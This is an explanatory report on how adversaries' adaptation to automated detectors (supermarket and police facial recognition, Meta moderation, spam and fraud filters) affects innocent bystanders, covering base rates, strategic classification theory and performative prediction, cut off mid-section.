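# Do bystanders pay when adversaries adapt to AI classifiers?

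## What a detector gets wrong, and who counts as a bystander

Banks, e-mail services, welfare agencies, police forces and armies use automated classifiers to pick a few people out of many, such as fraudsters among account holders, spammers among senders or fighters among civilians. The people they are looking for react. A spammer rewrites the message or a fraudster moves money through somebody else's account, and whoever runs the classifier changes it in reply. Most of the people screened take no part in this contest, but it can still harm them. An organisation struggling with evasive fraudsters may start to block more honest customers, or may put them to more trouble to avoid a block. Whether that happens is partly a question of arithmetic and partly one of evidence, and it is easy to confuse the two.

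In this report, a *detector* is a classifier whose adverse verdict leads somebody to block, freeze, search, accuse or attack. It may be a trained model or a list of hand-written rules, and it *flags* a person when it returns that verdict. The *operator* runs the detector and decides how strict it is. *Adversaries* are the people the operator wants to catch, and they want to avoid being flagged. *Bystanders* are everyone else the detector can flag or burden. *Adaptation* is a change adversaries make in their behaviour because of the detector.

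For seven months in 2024, Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, ran live facial recognition technology (FRT) in 25 supermarkets. Software compared each visitor's face with a watchlist of people who had done serious harm, especially violent offenders, and the rules required two trained employees to verify a match. Foodstuffs is the operator, the people on the watchlist are the adversaries, and the other customers are bystanders. An adversary might adapt by pulling down a hat. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, many of them on repeat visits, and the software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

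Who counts as a bystander depends on what the operator is looking for, and the distinction can be awkward. London's Metropolitan Police, in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reported that officers at the Notting Hill Carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The police had deliberately put the other 27 on the watchlist, so the software made no mistake in flagging them, even though the stops found no breach. They are therefore not bystanders in the sense used here. Someone who objects to those stops is objecting to the watchlist rather than to the detector's accuracy.

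### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually gives each person or item a score, and the operator picks a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags that person or item. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition sessions, lists a threshold of 0.64 for a six-hour session in King Street, Hammersmith, on 8 January 2026. An estimated 20,955 faces passed the cameras, the watchlist held 16,844 people, and the software raised eight alerts, none of them false.

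A *false positive* is a bystander whom the detector flags, and a *false negative* is an adversary whom it misses. Since the two groups' scores nearly always overlap, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised its threshold from a 90% to a 92.5% likelihood that two images matched. The higher threshold makes staff less likely to confront the wrong shopper, but makes somebody on the watchlist more likely to walk in unnoticed.

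Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar change on a far larger scale. In early 2025 it raised the thresholds of the automated systems that remove posts, switched off some of the worst ones and gave others better signals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by half. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. This looks like a good trade-off, but reducing both errors at once would require a detector that better separates posts that break the rules from those that don't.

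### Rare targets

The *base rate* is the share of adversaries among everyone the detector screens. When it is low, even a good detector flags mostly bystanders. Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are adversaries, and flags 90% of adversaries and 1% of bystanders. It flags 900 adversaries and misses 100, and it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 bystanders. About 92% of the 10,890 people flagged are bystanders.

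With base rate *b*, false-positive rate *f* and detection rate *d*, the bystanders' share of all flags is *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*). When *b* is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on whether *f* is even smaller.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches networks for intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited it and found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions as low as one in a thousand. Collecting more data about each person does not reliably solve the problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that the more attributes a system compares, the more innocent people match several of them by chance, and that in a population of millions even very rare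 coincidences are certain to occur.

Who bears the burden depends on what the operator does with the flags. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a stark choice for employers who screen staff for spies. They can stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or pay for slow and expensive investigations of everybody who failed the test. The second option shifts much of the burden from bystanders to the operator, which is presumably why operators are tempted by the first.

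Mass screening can still produce few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police counted ten among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about 0.0003%. At that rate, the imaginary detector above would flag three bystanders instead of 9,990. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

### Four quantities that people confuse

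"How often is it wrong about innocent people?" can refer to the *false-positive rate*, which is the chance that the detector flags a given bystander (1% in the example), the number of bystanders flagged (9,990), or their share of all flags (92%). None of these figures includes the burden bystanders bear to avoid being flagged.

The first three can make the same system look very good or alarming. In the New Zealand supermarkets, 534 alerts were not confirmed matches. If all of them were mistakes, the system made one mistake in about 423,000 scans, but 31% of its alerts were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected less than one in a thousand of all posts. Since people made hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongly removed posts.

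Reports of London's false alert rate use two different measures. The police's "false alert rate" of 0.0003% is a share of faces. The local news site South East Londoner reported that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which can only be a share of alerts. An average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people in the police's count were from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the errors fall unevenly.

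The cost of avoiding a flag is the hardest of the four to see. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) describes a model that looks for job advertisements placed by people who exploit workers. The model relies mainly on how sophisticated the vocabulary is and how professional the pictures look, so it may also flag honest but cheaply made advertisements from small businesses, charities and employers in poorer countries. Such an employer could avoid the flag by hiring a copywriter and a photographer. The false-positive rate would then fall, even though the employer had paid to avoid being flagged. Theorists call the average of such costs the social burden.

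Distinguishing the four quantities matters most once adversaries adapt, because the quantities can move in different directions. The table below extends the example of a million people. The rates after the first row are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rates.

| Situation | False-positive rate | Adversaries detected | Bystanders flagged | Adversaries flagged | Bystanders' share of flags |
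|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 1% | 90% | 9,990 | 900 | 92% |
| Adversaries evade, threshold unchanged | 1% | 45% | 9,990 | 450 | 96% |
| Operator lowers the threshold to catch them again | 3% | 90% | 29,970 | 900 | 97% |
| Operator builds a better detector instead | 0.1% | 90% | 999 | 900 | 53% |

In the second row, no additional bystanders are harmed, even though innocent people make up a larger share of those flagged and the detector could fairly be called less reliable. In the third row, the share barely changes while the number of bystanders flagged triples, so anyone who tracks only the share will worry about the wrong row.

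### How adaptation reaches bystanders

Adaptation can harm bystanders most directly through the classifier's threshold. When adversaries evade detection, the operator sees more harm getting through and lowers the threshold to catch them again. Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, in response to an exceptional surge in violent content. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, records that this made Meta less likely to miss violating posts and more likely to remove innocent ones. The case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people near a Gaza hospital. Meta's systems removed it, and an automated process rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video only after the Board took up the case. More than two months after the attacks, Meta had still not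 returned to the old thresholds. The ruling describes no new way of evading the classifier, so the case shows how a lower threshold affects bystanders but provides little evidence about adaptation.

Adversaries can also come to resemble bystanders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines an *evasion attack* as a change to an item that makes a trained model misjudge it. It cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. They found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, using crude methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

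Resemblance alone does not harm bystanders. If the threshold and the model stay the same, the detector treats honest people as before and the adversaries get through, as in the table's second row. But the scores overlap more, so every threshold now catches fewer adversaries for the same number of bystanders flagged. This could happen to the recruitment model. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* expects that exploiters may use AI-generated content to polish their advertisements. The remaining crude advertisements would then come increasingly from honest employers with little money, and an operator that wanted to catch as many exploiters as before would have to flag more honest employers.

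Third, bystanders can be affected without any reaction from the operator, when adversaries work through their accounts, addresses or phones. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes NetNut, a network that sold access to the internet connections of at least two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes, most of whose owners didn't know. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections. A detector that scores addresses can correctly identify such a home as a source of malicious traffic but wrongly treat the household as the attacker. Google warns that the owners' legitimate traffic can be flagged or blocked.

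Finally, adversaries can corrupt the detector's training data, a tactic known as *poisoning*. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which researchers planted "spam" full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on it learned to treat those words as suspicious and flagged more legitimate mail. The attack is meant to cause false positives, because people stop using a filter that blocks enough real mail. The attackers in that experiment knew a lot about the filter, including its algorithm, features and training data, and operators can usually spot this damage by watching the filter's accuracy. But an operator who keeps retraining on fresh data gives attackers more chances to poison it.

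Adaptation doesn't always harm bystanders. Adversaries may escape detection, in which case the harm falls on their victims. When an exploiter's advertisement gets past the recruitment model, the worker who answers it may end up in forced labour, while honest employers notice no change. The operator may also respond with a better detector that makes fewer errors for everyone. According to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, a summary of press coverage, Meta reported that newer AI systems in early tests found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer errors.

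### What would count as evidence

To show that adaptation made things worse for bystanders, one needs their error rate before and after the adversaries changed their behaviour, and one needs to rule out other causes. The number of bystanders flagged is the number screened times the false-positive rate, so it grows whenever an operator screens more people, as the Metropolitan Police planned to do in late 2025. It can also grow because attacks become more numerous but no more sophisticated, as when more material arrives than human reviewers can handle. It can even grow by accident. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

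A study of whether bystanders fare worse can hold the operator's policy constant if the operator lowered its threshold for political reasons or because of a war. But if the operator lowered it because adversaries were evading detection, the lower threshold is the effect being studied, and holding it constant would erase that effect. The study therefore needs a record of why each policy change happened, as well as when.

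Often the detector's error rate before adversaries adapted is also missing. The recruitment model has trouble with low-budget employers because of the features it relies on, and it would have that trouble even if no exploiter knew about the model. A detector that was poor from the start will harm many bystanders, and people may wrongly blame adversaries for that harm.

The number of errors in Foodstuffs North Island's supermarket facial recognition trial is disputed. Foodstuffs acknowledged one misidentification, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity by talking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* pointed out that this makes five. The privacy inquiry found that staff had approached nine shoppers by mistake and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry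 into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen counted 117 possible failures of the checking procedure in the inquiry report. This is an upper bound, and probably a generous one, because in most of these cases the shop's notes were too vague to tell whether the procedure had failed. She also noted that the comparison shops, which had no cameras, gradually stopped reporting regularly.

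Large operators can do better by sampling. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a random selection of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers per post and a third to break ties. Meta uses the results to estimate its *precision*, the share of removals that were right. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. But precision is one minus the bystanders' share of flags, so it has the weakness shown in the table, which is that it can fall while no bystander is worse off. It also covers only posts that Meta removed, so it would miss the honest employer who paid a photographer to stay clear of a detector. The operator's records would count that case as a correct verdict.

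## When the people being classified change what the classifier sees

*Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their *features*, meaning anything the classifier measures, to get a better verdict. The honest employer who pays a photographer does this, and so does an exploiter who hires the same one. In this theory, whether bystanders end up with more errors or more expense depends largely on which of the two can afford the photographer.

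### The operator moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Its first example is school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The child then does no better at school, and the office loses a useful predictor.

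The model is a game between an operator, who publishes a classifier, and a subject, who is classified. The subject has true features *x* but, after reading the classifier, may present other features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The operator wants the classifier to label the subject correctly as an adversary or a bystander, and presenting different features doesn't change which one the subject is. The subject's payoff is the gain from a favorable label minus the cost of the disguise. Economists call a game in which one player commits and the other replies a *Stackelberg game*. Its *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the commitment that serves the operator best, given that the subject will choose the reply that is best for the subject.

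A subject's *best response* is to change nothing if they already pass. If they would fail, they look for the passing features that take the least effort to adopt, and adopt them if a good verdict is worth more than that effort. Otherwise, they change nothing and fail. Each subject will therefore change their features only so far, and an operator who knows that limit can make the rule stricter by the same amount.

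How well the operator can do depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues call a cost *separable* when *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest case, each set of features has its own cost, and moving to a more costly set costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs as much as 50 books, and going back down is free. For separable costs, they found an efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples and gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve against subjects who adapt under such costs. In a test on review spam, it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier well is NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient method.

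Separability is a stronger assumption than it looks. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* that it implies that, between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction has zero cost. In effect, it places everyone on a single scale where only moving up has a cost. Suppose one student has a school average of 85 and an SAT score of 1500, and another has 95 and 1300. Either would have to work to look like the other, because they are good at different things, but a separable cost function must let at least one of them switch at zero cost.

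Hardt and colleagues also assume that the people being classified know the classifier exactly. They consider secrecy a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can often work out the classifier's rule from its decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose bystanders' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and adversaries' scores follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size and the operator considers both kinds of error equally bad. The best threshold is then halfway between the two centres, at 1.5. The detector flags the 6.7% of bystanders who score above 1.5 and misses the 6.7% of adversaries who score below it.

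Now the adversaries learn to lower their scores by up to 1 point. If the threshold stays at 1.5, any adversary with a true score of 2.5 or less gets through, which is 30.9% of them. Bystanders notice no change, but the operator does and has to choose a new threshold *t*, knowing that it will catch only adversaries whose true score is above *t* + 1. For counting errors, this is the same as moving the adversaries' curve from 3 to 2, so the best threshold is now 1.0, halfway between 0 and 2. Both error rates are then 15.9%, which means adaptation alone has more than doubled the share of bystanders flagged.

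Whether adaptation lowers the best threshold depends on how much the operator minds flagging a bystander. If a false positive counts *k* times as much as a miss, the best threshold is the score at which the adversaries' curve is *k* times as high as the bystanders' curve, because a small move in either direction from there gains as much as it loses. Before adaptation, the ratio of the curves' heights at score *t* is *e* to the power 3*t* − 4.5, so the best threshold is 1.5 + ln(*k*)/3. After adaptation, the ratio is *e* to the power 2*t* − 2, so the best threshold is 1 + ln(*k*)/2. Adaptation therefore lowers the threshold only if ln(*k*) is below 3, which means *k* is below about 20.

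Above that, bystanders are better off. At *k* = 100 the operator raises the threshold from 3.04 to 3.30, which cuts the share of bystanders flagged from 0.12% to 0.05%. Disguise has made the detector so poor at telling adversaries from bystanders that a careful operator flags very few people. The detector now misses 90% of adversaries, up from 51%, and their victims bear the harm.

The number of people on each side has the same effect as the weights. If there are 999 bystanders for every adversary, as in the earlier example of a million people, each rise in the false-positive rate affects 999 times as many people, so *k* is 999 times larger. An operator should then respond to evasion by flagging more bystanders only if it thinks a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false positive. An operator looking for terrorists may well think that, but a supermarket probably shouldn't.

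Operators who aim for a fixed detection rate have no such limit. To keep catching 93.3% of adversaries, this operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.5, which would flag 30.9% of bystanders.

Now suppose bystanders can disguise themselves too, and equally well. With the threshold still at 1.5, anybody with a true score up to 2.5 can pass, so the detector flags just 0.6% of bystanders but misses 30.9% of adversaries. The operator's best response is to lower the threshold to 0.5, which fully offsets the disguise. The same people can then pass as when nobody adapted, and both error rates return to 6.7%. But the 24.2% of bystanders with true scores between 0.5 and 1.5 now have to disguise themselves to pass.

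| Who adapts | Threshold | Bystanders flagged | Adversaries missed | Bystanders who alter themselves to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Adversaries, and the operator does not reply | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Adversaries, and the operator replies | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Everyone, and the operator does not reply | 1.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| Everyone, and the operator replies | 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

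### The price of a correct verdict

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *social burden* for the average cost of getting a good verdict among everyone who deserves one. The average includes people who already pass, whose cost is zero, and people who would give up because the cost is too high. In the worked example, suppose each point of disguise costs 1 unit, which is also the value of a good verdict. If everyone can adapt and the operator lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, the social burden rises from 0.03 to 0.20.

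Their main theorem ties this burden to the operator's accuracy. It requires the costs of changing features to be *outcome monotonic*. Each set of features has a likelihood, which is the chance that a person who truly has those features deserves a good verdict. Moving to a higher likelihood has a cost, which grows with the size of the move, while moving to a lower one is free, much as it is harder to pay back a loan than to go bankrupt. The cost depends only on where a person starts and ends, so two people with the same features face the same costs even if one is honest and the other is not.

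The proof begins by showing that any classifier, however complicated, works like a single likelihood threshold. This is because everyone who needs to adapt does so in the easiest way, by adopting whichever accepted features have the lowest likelihood.

If nobody gamed the system, the operator would set the threshold at 0.5 and accept people who are more likely than not to deserve acceptance. With gaming, some people whose true likelihood is below 0.5 raise their scores to the threshold and are accepted. Raising the threshold excludes the least deserving of them first, so accuracy improves until someone with a true likelihood of 0.5 can only just reach it. Raising it further excludes people the operator wants to accept. Accuracy therefore has a single peak, at a threshold of 0.5 or higher.

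Raising the bar never lowers anyone's cost of reaching it. Accuracy changes only if someone who could reach the old bar at an acceptable cost can't do the same for the new one. That person's cost has risen, and since everyone in the model has some chance of being deserving, the social burden has risen too. So any rule more accurate than a bar of 0.5 also imposes a greater burden.

The theorem is about cost rather than error. If costs vary continuously, the operator at the peak accepts exactly the people it would have accepted without gaming. Deserving people therefore suffer no more mistakes, but many of them have to work to avoid one, as in the last row of the table.

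A similar effect appears in trained models. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports experiments showing that making a classifier robust to gaming can lead it to reject people who otherwise would not have wanted to game it. These people must then manipulate their features or risk a wrong verdict. According to the paper, nobody has yet found an adequate solution.

Milli and colleagues argue that operators should take gaming into account, and that the right bar often lies between 0.5 and the peak. Their clearest case is an aid organisation deciding whom to help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change how they look to the classifier, so a high bar would be cruel. But any aid that goes to people who game the system can't go to anyone else. They also suggest raising the bar gradually, because people take time to learn how a classifier works.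 Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

They also see merit in a different kind of equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the operator's rule only has to be the best one given how people currently behave, ignoring how they would react to a change. For the costs they study, every Nash equilibrium other than the Stackelberg one has a lower burden. When everyone can adapt in the worked example, any threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 is a Nash equilibrium. At 1.0, 13.6% of bystanders alter themselves instead of 24.2%, and the detector flags 2.3% of bystanders instead of 6.7%. The tradeoff is that the detector misses 15.9% of adversaries.

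### Letting only the adversaries adapt

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) had already objected to solutions that make honest people adapt to the classifier. For example, a spam filter might reach its best accuracy only if legitimate senders also rework their messages to get past it. That is a strange thing to ask of them, so in the paper's model only spammers adapt, and everyone else sends what they would have sent anyway.

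Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that the operator knows what disguise costs, and they let that cost differ from one spammer to the next. In each round, the operator deploys a classifier that adds up weighted features, and one person arrives. The operator sees only the features that person chose to present, and afterwards learns whether the person was a spammer. They measure success by *Stackelberg regret*, the gap between the operator's total loss and what it would have lost with the best single classifier in hindsight, accounting for how spammers would have responded to that classifier. For a broad family of cost functions, they give an efficient algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Honest senders speed up the learning because their mail doesn't change when the filter does, so the operator can calculate directly how a small change to the filter would have affected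 them.

This guarantee applies to the operator's total loss, which combines honest messages blocked and spam let through. Two filters could have the same regret even if one blocked far more honest mail.

When only adversaries can adapt, a bystander and an adversary with the same score face different costs, since the adversary can lower that score by a point and the bystander can't lower it at all. This breaks the assumption of Milli and colleagues that cost depends on features alone, and much of their analysis no longer holds. The operator can't regain its old accuracy, because the adversaries' scores have moved closer to the bystanders' scores, which haven't changed. The operator also doesn't necessarily become stricter. In the worked example, it becomes more lenient once *k* is above 20, whereas if everyone can adapt, the best threshold drops by exactly 1 whatever *k* is. Social burden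 also stops being a useful measure, since a bystander who can't adapt faces an infinite cost. The harm to bystanders appears as false positives instead.

An operator that responds to gaming may leave bystanders with more errors if they can't adapt and a greater burden if they can. Real bystanders presumably include both groups, and those who can adapt are unlikely to be a random sample.

### When adapting costs some people more

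Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, divide applicants into an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, for whom every change to what the classifier sees is at least as hard. Their running example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Families with money can buy coaching that raises a student's score without preparing the student better for college. Both groups contain qualified and unqualified people. The operator knows how hard changes are for each group but must publish one rule for everybody.

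If the operator faced only one group, it could set a perfect threshold at the highest score a barely qualified person would pay to reach. That score is higher for the advantaged group, because the same amount of money raises its members' scores more. Any sensible single threshold for both groups lies between these two thresholds. Unqualified members of the advantaged group can then pay to get over it, while qualified members of the disadvantaged group fall short. In this report's terms, false positives fall only on the disadvantaged group, and adversaries get through only in the advantaged group. The relative weight the operator gives the two errors affects how many of each there are, but not which group each occurs in.

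The result assumes that the operator can't treat the groups differently and that anyone who would qualify in the advantaged group would also qualify in the disadvantaged one. The first assumption often holds because the law forbids separate rules. The second allows that a given score may mean more when a disadvantaged student earns it.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can make some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off except the operator. In their example, the groups are equal in size, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people qualify at 0.4 in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the operator's best threshold is about 0.398. At that threshold, the classifier classifies every disadvantaged applicant correctly but wrongly admits advantaged applicants with true scores from 0.272 to 0.4.

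When the operator can offer a subsidy, it chooses to pay about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold to about 0.546. It no longer misclassifies anyone in the advantaged group, but it now rejects disadvantaged applicants with true scores from 0.3 to 0.348, all of whom are qualified. Disadvantaged applicants who are still admitted pay more than before, despite the subsidy. With the example's cost functions, one whose true score is 0.39 used to spend about 0.08 to pass and now spends about 0.77, on a scale where admission is worth 1.

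This happens because the subsidy narrows the gap between the groups, so the operator can shut out unqualified advantaged applicants without losing too many qualified disadvantaged ones. The operator could avoid this by paying the subsidy and keeping its classification standard the same. Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which the operator and both groups would all prefer that nobody could alter their features.

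Milli and colleagues find a similar inequality in social burden. If two groups have the same features but every change is κ times as burdensome for one of them, the difference between their social burdens is κ − 1 times the advantaged group's burden, so it tends to grow as the operator raises the threshold. Under a mild extra condition on how burdensome changes are, the difference also grows when changes are equally burdensome for both groups but deserving members of one group tend to start lower.

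Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores, scaled from 0 to 100. They counted borrowers as deserving if they didn't fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Deserving black borrowers tended to have lower scores than deserving white borrowers. The researchers assumed that each extra point takes a fixed amount of effort to gain, and calculated the difference in burden between the two groups at every possible threshold. The difference in burden grew as the threshold rose, and grew faster when they assumed that gaining points takes black borrowers more effort. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the amounts of effort are assumptions, and the researchers didn't observe anybody gaming a score. The results show how a stricter threshold would affect the two groups, but they aren't evidence that gaming has made any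 lender stricter.

An audit of error rates could miss this inequality. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that groups can bear unequal burdens even when the same share of deserving people is accepted in each group, which here means equal false-positive rates. One group may have to do more to reach the same rate.

### Newer models with weaker assumptions

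Most of these results assume that subjects know the rule, which is rarely true of a fraud detector. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the operator announces several possible classifiers and keeps secret which one it will use. Subjects are cautious and adapt only if they can satisfy all of them. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem solving or algorithms. Applicants who are good at only one would have to prepare for the other, and many would find that too much work.

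Adding candidate rules to a given list can only increase the social burden, because subjects have more rules to satisfy. But an operator that can keep its rule secret may also choose a different one. In tests with simulated subjects whose features came from bell curves, accuracy rose with the number of candidates, while the social burden first fell and then rose moderately, so a little secrecy was better for both sides than none. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues, because subjects no longer know the rule and the cost of a change is measured as ordinary distance, so even a change for the worse has a cost. The type of secrecy also matters, since hiding only the threshold has much the same effect as raising the cost of disguise and can't raise accuracy above the best that is possible without gaming.

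Secrecy also affects groups differently. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani study people who see a blurred version of a scoring rule. People who take it at face value waste effort on features that barely affect their score, and those who can change most easily waste the most. If people instead combine what they see with their prior beliefs, the gap between groups is often smallest when the operator reveals an intermediate amount about the rule. But a small gap can be a poor goal, and among people who take the blurred rule at face value, both groups do best when the operator reveals the full rule.

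An operator may not be able to keep its classifier secret for long. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares hiding a fixed classifier with holding a public lottery, in which the operator publishes a set of classifiers and draws one at random for each person. Hiding could work better while subjects acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they pooled a small number of observations, which a fraud ring can easily do. The lottery still works because people who know the odds can't tell which classifier will be drawn.

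In the simplest example of a lottery, the operator becomes more accurate overall but bystanders end up considerably worse off. Adversaries sit in the middle of a line, with equal groups of deserving people to their left and right, and every adversary can get past any single threshold. The best single threshold therefore misses every adversary and flags well under a third of deserving people, for an overall error rate of 61%. If the operator instead tosses a coin between two thresholds, each adversary has to choose one to get past and fails half the time. The overall error rate falls to 50%, but the lottery wrongly flags half of the deserving people.

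Randomness can help with another problem, the sharp differences a fixed threshold can create between similar people. When everyone can adapt in the worked example and the threshold is 0.5, a bystander with a true score of 1.49 gives up almost the full value of a good verdict to pass, while one with a true score of 1.51 doesn't adapt and fails. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed thresholds create such differences under fairly general conditions, and that drawing the threshold from a sufficiently spread-out distribution removes them. Their formula averages a person's burden of adapting over the possible thresholds, as if people learned which threshold was drawn before they adapted. This lottery is therefore gentler than the one Geary and Gouk study.

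Many operators send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that an operator who makes the best use of referrals never does worse, by its own measure, than it would without them, and that referrals can deter people from disguising themselves. In their worked case, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, people above 0 deserve to pass, and a referral is less than half as bad for the operator as an error. If people can raise their scores by up to 1 point, half of the undeserving disguise themselves and pass when there are no referrals. The operator does best by referring everybody who scores between −1 and 1. Undeserving people can then no longer reach a passing score, so none of them tries.

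Deserving people with true scores between 0 and 1, however, can disguise themselves to avoid the review, and in the model they all do. They make up half of all deserving people, none of whom needed a disguise before. The operator's loss doesn't include this burden. But in the model, a referral is worth nothing to the person referred. If a reviewer could clear deserving people quickly, they would have less reason to disguise themselves.

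Operators may not know how much adversaries can disguise themselves. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) treats the cost of changing features as uncertain and lets it depend on the decision rule. An operator that guards against this uncertainty can end up flagging more bystanders. In the worked example, if only adversaries can adapt and the operator fears disguises of 2 points when they can manage only 1, it will set the threshold at 0.5 and flag 30.9% of bystanders instead of 15.9%.

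In all these models, one person's manipulation of their features does not directly harm anyone else. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) lets subjects harm each other. If every parent buys books, books become expensive. If too many applicants claim to be top of their class, the university may start auditing applications. In the paper's example of a bank that becomes stricter as more applicants manipulate their reports, the harm one applicant does to another is the square of the total amount by which the two have altered their features, so an applicant who alters nothing is still harmed when the other cheats.

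Hossain and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is exactly one stable pattern of behaviour among the subjects, and that an operator can learn a good classifier for it. One condition is that any two subjects harm each other equally. This seems reasonable for rival applicants who all exaggerate a bit, but it fits fraud poorly. A fraudster who provokes an audit makes honest customers lose time and money, but they do him no harm.

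## Retraining on data the classifier has already changed

The operators in strategic classification choose a rule by predicting how people will respond to it. Many real operators instead run a detector for a while, collect fresh data and retrain it. But the fresh data come from people who have already reacted to the old detector and will soon react to the new one. *Performative prediction* is the study of this loop, in which deploying a model changes the data its operator later uses to judge and retrain it. The loop can harm bystanders even if the operator makes no mistake in any single round, because each retraining may flag more of them to catch adversaries who will have changed their behavior by the time the new detector is running.

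The worry is older than machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that some forecast must still come true, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Continuity matters because a line that jumps can miss the diagonal.

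### Stable models and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, brought this problem into machine learning. Their central device is the *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, such as a threshold or the weights on different features, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

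PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ)

where the loss ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on a case.

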